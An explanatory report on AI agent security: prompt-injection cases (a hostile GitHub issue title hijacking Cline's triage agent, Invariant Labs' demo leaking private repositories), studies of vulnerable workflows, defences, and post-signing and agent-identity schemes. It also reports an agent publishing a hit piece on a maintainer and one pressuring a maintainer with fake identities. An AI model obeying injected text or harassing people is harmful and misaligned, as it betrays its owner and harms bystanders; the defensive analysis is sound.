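The release differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added command, which installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours before Cline published a clean version. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads.

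LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline that counts each of these downloads as a compromised machine. One build server can download the same package many times, and some services copy packages without running them. The number of people affected could therefore be well below 4,000, but nobody has published a count. Cline's audit found no unauthorized versions of its code editor extensions.

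Cline and outside researchers also disagree about the harm. Rizwan says that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". This seems too generous, because the release installed an agent that can run commands on people's computers, and did so without asking them. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells protection against such releases, calls OpenClaw a persistent backdoor and cites a critical flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. But the added command fetched the latest version, which in mid-February should no longer have had that flaw, and Likhith reports no case of anyone taking over an installed copy. The damage was limited mainly because the intruder chose a fairly harmless payload, though it would have been just as easy to add a program that stole passwords.

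StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record linking a package to the source code and workflow that produced it. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had one, while Rizwan's wording suggests that Cline introduced them with the clean version. Likhith reproduces registry data showing that GitHub Actions published at least one earlier release, which gives his account some support. Either way, npm accepted the release without an attestation, so its absence could alert only people who checked for one.

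### A request to look at some issues

An agent on its owner's computer can fail in the same way, and it may have access to much more than one project. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed this with Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop app. Invariant's researchers connected the app to GitHub through an MCP server, a program that gives a model access to an outside service.

The demonstration account had one public repository, containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent followed those instructions by reading the private repositories and publishing some of their contents in a public pull request. The leaked information included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

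Invariant Labs set up the user and the data for the demonstration, and it gives no success rate. It argues that any agent using the GitHub MCP server is exposed, whatever its model, although it tested only Claude Desktop. The argument is fairly convincing because the server was working as intended. The owner's agent used the owner's access to request files that the owner was allowed to read.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have prevented the leak, but it would also stop an agent from doing ordinary work that involves two repositories, such as updating a program and its documentation. The rule would not have protected Cline, whose agent needed only one repository to do the damage.

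### How many workflows have this weakness

The weakness at Cline was already publicly known. In December 2025, the month Cline added its triage agent, the security company Aikido published Daelman's research on the same pattern under the name PromptPwnd. Aikido had found the pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies and had shown that an issue could make Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, publish its own secrets. The researchers tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of their report.

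Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed a similar attack called "Comment and Control" in April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

Guan and his collaborators then looked for vulnerable workflows on a large scale. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach an agent, how the workflow changes the text on the way, and which tools the agent can use. The program then keeps revising a hostile text until it works under those conditions. They report that an attacker could hijack 4,174 GitHub workflows, which rely on 15 widely used actions (ready-made workflow components).

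A second study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer vulnerable workflows. The team examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their program flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and they confirmed that 496 were exploitable. If each was in a different workflow, 3.7% of the workflows were exploitable. The gap between the studies may partly exist because the two teams collected their workflows separately and because Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a maintainer has to start the agent.

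Both figures are counts of opportunities for break-ins, not of actual break-ins, and many of these opportunities will probably stay open for some time. Wang and colleagues prioritized reporting 187 of the previously unknown vulnerabilities and received 26 responses, so Khan's difficulty in getting an answer from Cline was not unusual.

### The agent had the author's name

Cline's workflow put the author's username into the prompt, just below the issue's title. GitHub had correctly authenticated the account glthub-actions, and the title reached Claude unaltered. Claude then treated the stranger's title as if it came from the maintainers and used their access to carry out its instructions. No rule outside the model limited what an issue's author could get the agent to do. Rizwan writes that Cline's setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

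Claude could not have judged from the author's name alone how far to trust the title. GitHub also records whether an author is a collaborator on the project, and some maintainers pass this information to their agents. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes one workflow that lets its agent use collaborator status "as a private signal". Another, in a repository for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, includes an instruction to treat the text of issues and comments as untrusted input.

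These instructions may well help, but they are only text in the model's context. The Gemini workflow that Fendley and colleagues describe had a similar warning, more safety rules, and a short list of permitted commands. Their program found text that got past all of them and extracted credentials. For limits to hold when the model makes a mistake, software outside the model has to enforce them.

### Letting only trusted contributors start the agent

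One such limit is on who can start the agent. By default, the official GitHub actions for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run only for people with write access, meaning permission to change the project's code. If Cline had kept this setting, a stranger's issue would not have started Claude.

The check itself can be flawed. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version let through every GitHub App, a kind of account for programs, without checking its permissions. Anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on any public repository. Anthropic fixed this flaw in January, four days after RyotaK reported it.

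In a survey of AI tools, Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 actions let maintainers control who can start them. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions didn't use a language model and only 160 were full agents. The actions from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the best known, do have this control.

The bigger problem is that the write-access check conflicts with the agent's job. Most people who report bugs to a public project can't change its code, so a triage agent that ignores them is of little use. Anthropic's example triage workflow turned the check off for everyone, with a comment that this was required if users without write access create issues. Many projects copied the example, including its vulnerability.

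A maintainer could instead read each issue before starting the agent. The check would pass because the maintainer has write access, but the agent would still be reading a stranger's text, as it did at the owner's request in the Invariant Labs demonstration. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways to get an attack past a maintainer who reads the issue. The attacker can hide instructions in parts of the text that GitHub doesn't display, or submit a harmless issue and edit it after the maintainer has read it.

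RyotaK found a version of the second trick that used a trusted person's issue. The attacker would hijack a triage agent that had permission to edit issues, then wait for someone with write access to open an issue that called on Claude. If the attacker changed the text before Claude fetched it, Claude would read the attacker's words under the trusted person's name. Nagli's test edit on Moltbook had the same effect. GitHub would have recorded the edit, but the agent didn't check that record. Anthropic has since made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts, presumably including those edited only to correct a typo.

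Permissions for trusted contributors also depend on maintainers choosing the right people, and agents may try to influence that choice. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a test had used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer.

### Taking away secrets and tools

If strangers have to be able to start the agent, maintainers can still limit what a successful attack would achieve. The only secret directly exposed in Cline's triage workflow was the key for using Claude, so keeping publishing secrets out of that workflow was not enough to protect them. Khan therefore recommended taking away the agent's shell and its ability to write files, and keeping cached files out of any workflow that can publish a release. He also suggested publishing the nightly versions under a separate name, with tokens that couldn't publish the regular versions.

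These changes have small drawbacks. Builds take a few minutes longer without the cache, and users of the nightly version have to switch to a new package. Without a shell, a triage agent can still read an issue and search the code, but it can't run the program to check whether the reported bug is real.

Some access is harder to remove. The agent needs a key for its model, and somebody who steals the key can run up charges. An agent that labels issues needs permission to write to them. On GitHub, that permission also lets it edit other people's issues, which RyotaK's attack relied on.

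An agent without tools can also do harm if another program acts on its answer without checking it. Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from OpenAI's Codex repository, in which a model reads each new issue and returns a list of labels, and a separate script applies whatever labels it receives. A hostile issue could therefore change what the script does by changing the model's answer. Here the worst result is probably some wrong labels, but the same arrangement would be dangerous if the script published software.

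RyotaK advises against letting strangers trigger Claude Code at all, even with few permissions, and says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass its permission system and run commands. Cline removed its triage agents and said that any future automation would be read-only and have no shell. Read-only access would have blocked the attack on Cline, but an agent that can read private files can still leak them if its answers are public.

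### Asking a person first

Software can also ask a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Desktop did this by default at the time of the Invariant Labs demonstration, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

If a project receives 40 issues a day and an agent takes five actions on each, a maintainer has to review 200 approval requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Reading the 40 issues without an agent might take less time. Volunteers who brought in an agent because they couldn't keep up are unlikely to examine every request carefully.

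Requiring approval only for rare and serious steps, such as releases, is much less work. Cline told Khan that its regular release process already required a maintainer's approval. But someone used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 directly to npm, bypassing that approval.

Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through GitHub Actions, so someone who stole an old token could no longer use it to bypass the release process. An attacker who took over the nightly workflow might still be able to publish from it, unless a maintainer also has to check and approve a new version every night.

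## Signing every post and logging it where it cannot be quietly changed

If TideTable signs each post with its own private key, readers can check the author and text themselves, whichever server they got the post from. They no longer have to rely on a platform's database to link the post to TideTable.

Nostr, a social media protocol from 2019, works this way. It has no central server. Authors send their posts to relays, servers that store the posts and pass them on to readers. Anyone can run a relay.

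### How an author signs a post

*NIP-01*, Nostr's basic specification, defines a post as an "event" with seven fields: the author's public key, the time, a number for the kind of post, a list of tags, the text, an identifier and a signature. Suppose TideTable wants to publish "The backup script is safe to run." Its software takes four steps.

1. It writes the public key, time, kind, tags and text in a fixed order as one line. The rules cover even spaces and line breaks, because every program has to produce exactly the same line from the same post.
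2. It runs the line through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. The result is the post's identifier.
3. It signs the identifier with TideTable's private key.
4. It sends the event to one or more relays, and each relay replies that it has accepted or refused it.

A reader's software repeats the first two steps, compares the result with the identifier it received, and then checks the signature against the public key.

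Nostr uses Schnorr signatures, which are easier to follow with small numbers than with the elliptic curve that Nostr uses. Suppose everyone has agreed to work with powers of 2 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. TideTable picks a private key, *x* = 7, and publishes the public key

*P* = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.

To sign, it picks a fresh random number, *k* = 5, and computes *R* = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. It hashes *R*, *P* and the post's identifier together to get a number *e*, say 3. It then computes

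*s* = *k* + *ex* = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which reduces to 4 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.

The signature consists of *R* and *s*. A reader can compute *e* and check that 2ˢ = *R* × *P*ᵉ. Here, 2⁴ is 16, and 9 × 13³ also leaves a remainder of 16. They match because 2ᵏ⁺ᵉˣ is the same as 2ᵏ × (2ˣ)ᵉ. Anyone could find *x* in this example by trying 11 values, but a real private key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers.

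Suppose an intruder changes "backup" to "cleanup" in the stored post. The new text has an unrelated SHA-256 hash, so the identifier no longer matches. If the intruder replaces the identifier too, *e* changes, say to 8. The right side of the check then comes to 18, while the left side is still 16. The intruder needs TideTable's private key to find an *s* that works for the new text. They could sign with their own key, but then the post would have to carry their public key instead of TideTable's.

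Votes and replies on Nostr refer to a post by its identifier, which changes whenever the text does. A changed post therefore starts with no votes, whereas on Moltbook an intruder could change a popular post and keep its votes.

### When the host keeps the key

Bluesky, a social network that had over 10 million users by October 2024, runs on the AT Protocol, which also uses signatures, but differently. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) explains that each user's posts, likes and follows form a repository. After every change, the software computes one hash covering the whole repository and signs that hash. Relays check these signatures before passing updates on.

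The main difference is who usually holds the signing key. Users can run their own host on a cheap computer, but most have an account with a hosting company, which keeps the key and signs for them. This is much easier for users, who log in as they would anywhere else.

If the host signs posts for its users, a signature shows only that the host vouches for the post. If an intruder changed stored text without access to the key, verification would still fail. But an intruder who controls the host's signing software could publish validly signed posts in any user's name. If Moltbook had kept private keys in the same exposed table as its API keys, signing would have given no protection.

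### Clawstr, a network of agents that sign their posts

Clawstr is a forum for AI agents built on Nostr. Gleason's launch announcement, *Clawstr*, presents it as an answer to Moltbook's leaks and central control. An agent creates its own key pair and can post immediately, without registering or having a human owner confirm the account on X. Clawstr therefore has no central table of API keys or owners' email addresses, which were among the data that leaked at Moltbook.

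Gleason's sample post has a tag that labels the author as an AI agent. The signature covers the tag, so nobody else can remove it unnoticed, but the author adds the tag, and a human author could add it too. The agent also still depends on one website. A copy of Clawstr's skill file lists a heartbeat file that agents fetch from Clawstr's own site. Whoever controls that site can change what agents do on their next visit, as on Moltbook, and signing posts doesn't prevent this.

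There is very little evidence on how Clawstr has fared. Its agents were still talking to one another in June 2026, when an account called forgemaster answered a welcome message with what looks like its model's private reasoning, beginning "Alright, the user is working on Clawstr and wants to introduce themselves." There are no known figures for how many agents use Clawstr, and nobody seems to have published a study of attacks on it. If it has had fewer problems than Moltbook, that may be because attackers have had less reason to target it.

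### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature covers one post (or one version of a repository), so it can't show that other posts are missing. If a relay deletes TideTable's post, the rest of TideTable's posts still pass signature checks. The AT Protocol deliberately lets users delete records without leaving a trace, according to its *Repository* specification. Each signed version has a field that could link it to the previous one, but that field is almost always empty.

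A relay can also store a post but withhold it from some readers. It could deliver a cryptocurrency scam without the comment warning about it, and everything the reader received would still have a valid signature. Authors can reduce this risk by using several relays. If each of three relays has an independent 1% chance of failing to supply a post, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But the failures aren't independent if one operator runs all three relays, or if an attacker has a reason to suppress that particular post.

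The date on a Nostr post is the author's claim. Documentation for one Nostr library on pkg.go.dev includes the warning "never trust a timestamp!" Relays may refuse posts whose dates are too far from the current time, but they don't have to. Someone who steals TideTable's key in March can therefore sign a post dated January, when no one had reason to doubt the key.

An old post can cause trouble even if it was honest when written. Suppose TideTable recommended a download in January and the web address has since changed hands. An attacker can replay the old post by sending it to a relay again, and its signature will still be valid. The attacker can't change the post's date or topic group, because the signature covers both. A reader can protect itself by ignoring old posts and posts whose identifiers it has already seen. An agent that starts each visit with an empty context would need separate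 software to store those identifiers.

### A log built as a hash tree

An append-only log can expose most of these tricks. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs certificates, the files a browser uses to check which public key belongs to a website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, describes these logs. A website's owner can watch them and notice a certificate they never asked for. A log of agents' posts could work the same way.

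Suppose the log has eight posts. The operator hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ is the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. It hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the last two together to get a single hash, called the root. Changing any post changes the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of posts.

A reader who has the third post can check that it is in the log without downloading the other seven. The operator supplies only *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and the reader computes *h*₃ from the post and checks that

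*H*(*H*(*h*₁₂, *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)), *h*₅₆₇₈) = root,

where *H* is the hash function.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of eight posts takes three hashes and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the 20-hash proof is 640 bytes long, and doubling the number of posts adds only 32 bytes. Moltbook reported about 16.6 million posts and comments in late March 2026. A proof for any of them would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

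When the log grows, the operator can use the same tree to prove that the new version still contains every old entry in the same order. A reader who kept an earlier root can ask for this proof, and the operator can't produce it after removing or changing an old post. The log also limits backdating. A post dated January that first appears under a root published in March may be genuine, but readers have good reason to be suspicious.

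Authors can also get a signed receipt when they submit a post. If the post is later missing from the log, the receipt is evidence against the operator. A platform can still refuse a post without issuing a receipt, which leaves the author without that evidence.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. Suppose TideTable's owner reports that TideTable's key has been stolen. The operator includes the report in the log it shows to TideTable and omits it from the log it shows to everyone else. Each log passes every check when examined alone. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) call this a split-view attack in *Fortress*. They note that existing designs all depend on something outside the server to catch it, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate channel through which auditors compare what they have received.

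One solution is to have several independent witnesses sign each root after checking that the log has only grown since the last root they signed. If there are *n* witnesses and readers accept only roots with at least *t* signatures, an operator needs 2*t* signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest or compromised. With only three required signatures, one could be enough.

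The witnesses don't need to read or judge the posts, so they have little work to do. But they must be independent, because five witnesses on servers the platform controls would give no more protection than one.

Kucherenko and colleagues try to replace special witnesses with users' contacts. In their design, users sign the hash they received from the server and send it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. When a user replaces a key, the others accept the new one only after a majority of that user's contacts confirm it. Either everybody gets the same data, or at least one honest user gets proof that the server cheated.

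This design would be hard to use on a forum like Moltbook. Users sometimes have to check a key with a contact outside the server, for example by scanning a code on a friend's phone, but many agents know each other only through the forum, and their owners may never have met. An attacker could surround an agent with Sybil accounts that confirm whatever the attacker wants. Kucherenko and colleagues also assume that every user is always online, and they call their design a first proof of feasibility.

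### Moltbook's open database, replayed

The table shows how the attacks on Moltbook would have turned out if agents had kept their own private keys and signed every post.

| Action | Signed posts | Signed posts in a witnessed log |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the agents table to post as TideTable | Fails, because the table has only public keys | Fails for the same reason |
| Changing the text of a stored post | Readers that check the signature reject it | Readers that check reject it |
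| Deleting a stored post | Readers may not notice | Anyone comparing the log with the site can find the gap |
| Adding votes | Works with newly created keys | Works, but the votes stay on record |
| Reading private messages and email addresses | Works | Works |
| Publishing a hostile post from a new key | Works | Works, but the post stays on record |

A reading agent that recomputed the identifier of the post Nagli edited would have found the mismatch and dropped the post. Visitors to the website would probably still have seen the new text, unless the page itself checked signatures and hid it.

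Signatures would have helped most after the repairs. Wiz warned that the exposure raised questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and karma scores. Moltbook could have answered the question about posts by checking every signature. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a Nostr-based identity system for agents, in which checking one signed record took about 0.0165 milliseconds on an Apple computer. At that speed, checking the 16.6 million posts and comments of late March would take less than five minutes. Moltbook would also not have needed to work out who should receive new tokens, because the intruders could not have copied the private keys.

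The hostile posts that researchers counted on Moltbook would have passed every check, because their authors didn't pretend to be anyone else. On Nostr, anyone can freely create new identities, so a spammer who publishes 5,000 posts in a minute could sign each with a different key and avoid a limit on posts per account. Signing posts does not by itself link a key to a responsible owner.

Relays can reduce floods by limiting connections from one internet address or by requiring proof of work, in which the author's computer keeps changing the post slightly until its identifier starts with enough zeros. In an example from Nostr's specification, a relay asks for a difficulty of 30, which takes about a billion attempts on average. A flood would then require a lot of computation, but an attacker who needs only one persuasive post can easily do the work.

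### Lost and stolen keys

If an owner loses a Moltbook token, the platform can issue a new one. On Nostr, the public key is the account, so an agent that loses its private key also loses its name and reputation. Anyone who steals the key can keep posting as the agent indefinitely. Larsen and Moghaddam note that Clawstr doesn't specify any way to replace a key.

Their own proposal is pre-rotation. When TideTable creates its identity, its owner also creates a second key pair and publishes a hash of the second public key. If somebody steals the first private key, the owner announces the second public key, and readers accept it only if its hash matches the published one. The thief can't announce a valid replacement without the second private key. In tests, replacing the key took about a quarter of a second, and readers rejected every competing replacement.

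This works only if the owner keeps the second key somewhere other than the agent's disk, because a thief who copies the whole disk would otherwise get both keys. The method may also be less safe for readers who are new to the agent. Relays may discard old versions of an identity record, so a thief might be able to publish a new version with a different hash, and a new reader might never see the original. An append-only log would keep the first version and show which came earlier.

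The AT Protocol lets users replace their signing keys through an identity record that lists the current key. Signatures made with an earlier key then become harder to check, because a signed version of the repository doesn't identify the key used to sign it. The specification therefore recommends signing the repository again whenever the key changes.

### Keys on the agent's own machine

An agent that signs its own posts needs constant access to a private key, and many agents can read any file on their owner's computer. Agents have already published their Moltbook API keys by accident. An attacker could just as easily write a post that asks for a private key.

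The owner can keep the key in a separate program or device that signs posts on request but never reveals the key. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't steal the key, but can still have the agent request signatures, which will be valid. If the infected agents in the laboratory worm tests had signed their replies, every copy of the attack would have had a genuine signature from a familiar agent, which might have made it more convincing.

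The signing program can limit the damage by allowing only a few posts an hour or by asking the owner to approve unusual ones. A public log helps the owner notice misuse. The owner can compare the logged posts signed with the agent's key against the agent's own records, much as a website's owner watches for unexpected certificates. This would reveal posts by someone who stole the key, but it would be less useful against a hijacked agent. The agent's own records would probably include the hostile posts, so somebody would have to read them.

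### Deletion required by law

Platforms sometimes have to remove posts, for instance because they are illegal or contain someone's private information. A log from which nobody can remove anything seems to make this impossible.

The log can store hashes and leave the text in an ordinary database. When the platform deletes a text, its hash stays in the tree, and all the other proofs still work. Readers can see that there was a post at that position but not what it said. The operator could add a signed note acknowledging each deletion and giving the reason.

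A plain hash can still reveal a short text. If a deleted post contained a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The platform can prevent this by adding a long random number to each post before hashing it for the log, then deleting that number along with the text. Nostr would need this as an extra step because a post's ordinary identifier lacks this protection. Whether a platform can keep the hash and still meet a legal duty to erase personal data may depend on the country and the case.

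Gleason advertises that no central authority can delete an account on Clawstr, and that if one relay refuses a post, its author can send it to another. This protects agents from an unfair operator, but it means nobody can remove a worm or a stolen password from the whole network at once.

### Readers that never check

These protections depend on the reader's app checking the signatures. *Not in The Prophecies* (Kimura, Ito and colleagues, 2025) found several Nostr apps that accepted forged posts because they skipped this check. Others could mistake a forged profile for a real one because they trusted an identifier supplied by the relay instead of recomputing it from the content. An attacker could use a forged profile to redirect Bitcoin tips. The affected apps included past versions of Damus, which had at least 100,000 downloads on iOS.

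The researchers first reported problems in June 2023, and the developers fixed or removed many of the vulnerable features over the following year. But similar mistakes still occur. RustSec's *Wallet event parsers accept unauthenticated events* (2026) describes a Nostr library that decrypted and processed wallet messages before checking who had signed them. A malicious relay could therefore pass off its own messages as coming from the user's wallet.

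Kimura and colleagues argue that apps should not leave signature checks to relays to save battery power, because a malicious relay can skip them. They also point to apps that check every post with negligible delay. Users can't see the difference between an app that checks signatures and one that doesn't until somebody sends a forged post.

Agents could easily repeat this mistake. Moltbook's skill has the model send simple web requests and read whatever comes back, and a model can't reliably compute SHA-256 just by reading a post. An attacker could also write "signature verified" in the text, and the model might treat the post as verified. The agent's software therefore has to check each post and drop any that fail before they reach the model.

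## Proving which agent is posting and who answers for it

Wiz's researchers found about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents in Moltbook's open database, an average of 88 agents per person. Wiz concludes that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The average may be misleading, because it assigns every account to one of the owners on file, and many accounts never had a confirmed owner. Most owners may have run one agent each while a few people registered hundreds of thousands of accounts with a short program, and Moltbook's readers had no way to tell whether this was the case.

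In February 2026, a single agent on GitHub caused a similar problem. Willison (2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Readers could see which account had published the attack, but not who ran the account.

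In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked the owner of the agent, MJ Rathbun, to come forward and prove ownership by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. About six days after the attack, someone contacted him anonymously and showed that they could post on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they hadn't told it to attack him. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed MJ Rathbun as unknown.

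### Four claims about an agent

People who ask for "verified agents" may want proof of any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same agent as before | A signature made with the same key | Whether the owner has changed the model or its instructions, or sold the key |
| It runs on a certain company's service | A request signed with a key that the company publishes | Which customer is using the agent |
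| A certain person answers for it | A record from an organization that checked the person and linked them to the agent | Whether the person approved this post, or lent their name to someone else |
| No human typed the text | Only indirect signs, such as activity records | Nearly everything |

A signature could have shown that MJ Rathbun used the same key throughout, but the agent's behavior might have changed completely in that time. It ran on several models, and the file that described its personality invited it to rewrite that file.

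The fourth claim is the hardest to prove. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. A program must have done most of this work, but its operator could have messaged it at any time. He also noticed that the operator's own post had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote in a word processor.

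In his later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. He was still unsure even though he had the operator's statement, a copy of the personality file and days of activity records, far more evidence than anyone has for an ordinary post.

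A signature doesn't prove that an agent wrote a post either. Damon, posting from an account that describes itself as an autonomous agent, claims in *Puppets and Weapons* that signed messages show that they came from the agent and not from "someone typing through me". But anyone who can use the agent's key can type a message and sign it. Hardware that certified which program produced a post wouldn't help much, because the owner could tell the model to repeat a prepared text word for word.

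### Moltbook's two tests

Moltbook's owner check concerns the third claim. The owner only has to confirm an email address and post a code on X, although the AI Safety Newsletter called this a "cryptographic verification process". The check is much the same as the one Shambaugh suggested and has the same weakness, which is that an X account doesn't need to carry a real name.

The open database made even this evidence doubtful, because a stranger could probably have used the exposed claim tokens to claim someone else's agent.

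The maths puzzle was meant to show that an agent is posting. The PyPI page for *moltbook-verify*, a program that solves these puzzles automatically, gives an example about a lobster, written with random capitals, broken words and stray punctuation. Once the text is tidied up, the task is to multiply the force of one claw, 23 newtons, by the force of the other, five newtons, which gives 115.

The program's developer points out that a person can read the garbled text in seconds, while small language models often fail. The test therefore blocks some of the agents Moltbook is for and admits the humans it should keep out. A strict time limit might stop people from solving it by hand, but not from using a program like this one.

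10a Labs also reports that people can pass the test by hand or with a language model, then use a program to publish through Moltbook's API. It doesn't estimate how many have done so. It cites the floods of posts on 31 January as a sign that a few people can get around Moltbook's checks, but those floods came before the test existed, so they aren't evidence that anyone got around it.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

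Websites often recognize a bot by the name it sends or by its IP address. But anyone can copy a name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses signatures instead. It builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signing parts of an HTTP request, the message a program sends to ask a web server for something.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how these signatures work. Suppose a company called AgentHost runs the agent TideTable on its servers, and TideTable visits Moltbook.

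1. AgentHost creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website.
2. When TideTable makes a request, AgentHost's software lists what the signature will cover. The list includes Moltbook's host name or the full web address of the request, the address of AgentHost's directory, the times when the signature was created and will expire, and an identifier for the key.
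3. The software signs this information with the private key. It sends the signature, the list and the directory's address in three headers, which are lines that come before the content of the request.
4. Moltbook fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. Moltbook then applies its own rules. It might allow AgentHost's agents a certain number of requests per minute, for example.

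A valid signature supports the second claim by showing that the request's signer holds a key that AgentHost publishes. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent means well. If AgentHost signs for all its customers with one key, Moltbook can't use the signature to tell TideTable from a spammer. Moltbook could do that, and also recognize TideTable on its next visit, if AgentHost gave each agent its own key and address.

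Many OpenClaw agents run on their owners' computers, so no company can sign for them. An owner can instead publish a key on their own website. MJ Rathbun's operator could have done this under an invented name, and Shambaugh could then have linked the agent to a website without learning who ran it.

The signature also does little to protect what TideTable writes. The text of a post is in the body of the request, which the signature doesn't have to cover. If it covers only the host name and the required details, anyone who captures the request can attach the signature to different text and send it to Moltbook until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. An agent can prevent this by also signing a hash of the body, but Meunier and Major don't require this because most bots only fetch pages.

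Even with the hash, the signature authenticates only the delivery. Moltbook would normally store just the text, so TideTable would still have to sign the post itself, as on Nostr, to protect it from later changes.

A stolen key can also keep working after AgentHost removes it from its directory, because a website that saved a copy of the directory will accept the key until it fetches the directory again. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy is valid for a day.

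Companies began using the protocol before it was finished. Elimelech reports in *web-bot-auth* that OpenAI signs requests from its web-browsing agent Operator, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that services from Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check them. In October 2025, the IETF set up a working group, which was due to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026. In September, the main document was still the first draft under the group's name, so the details could change.

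### Signed descriptions and limited permissions

Before an agent can give another agent a task, it needs to know what that agent can do and where to reach it. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, each agent publishes this information in an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, skills, address and login methods. Version 0.3, released that July, gave providers the option to sign their cards. A signature lets a reader detect if someone has replaced the address with an impostor's.

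A signed card can contain false claims. If TideTable's card lists weather reports as its only skill, the signature shows who made that claim, but TideTable can still post scams. The signature also doesn't cover the messages TideTable sends afterwards. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), which was an early draft in June 2026, proposes a similar card for Web Bot Auth, in which bots would state their purpose and how many requests to expect from them.

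Delegated authorization records what a person has allowed an agent to do, which neither the cards nor Web Bot Auth does. It usually uses OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. TideTable's owner would log in to an authorization server and approve, say, one hour of posting on Moltbook. The server would issue a token that recorded the permission and its expiry time, and Moltbook would check the token whenever TideTable posted. Extensions to OAuth let the token name both the owner and the agent.

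*Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) recommends short-lived tokens of this kind for agents. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the advice fits what happened at Moltbook. A thief who copied a one-hour token from the database could have used it for an hour at most, whereas Moltbook's API keys worked until somebody cancelled them.

How well the token supports the third claim depends on how well the authorization server has checked the owner. If the server accepts anyone with an email address, the token can be traced only to that address. The owner has also approved an hour of posting rather than each post, so the token would still be valid if a hostile instruction got TideTable to publish a scam during that hour. Victims could use the record to find out whom to contact, but a court might still have to decide whether the owner was to blame.

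### NIST's plans for agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to adapt widely used standards such as OAuth to agents. Their February concept paper comes from a cybersecurity center at NIST, the US standards agency. They note that MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside services, relies mainly on OAuth for authorization and follows version 2.1, which was then a draft. Their open questions include how to link an agent's identity to a human's and how an agent can prove that it has authority to act.

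The planned project would start with agents inside companies and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. This postpones Moltbook's problem, since nearly every agent there comes from an outside source. In a public comment, astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add identity standards for open networks and gave the AT Protocol as a working example.

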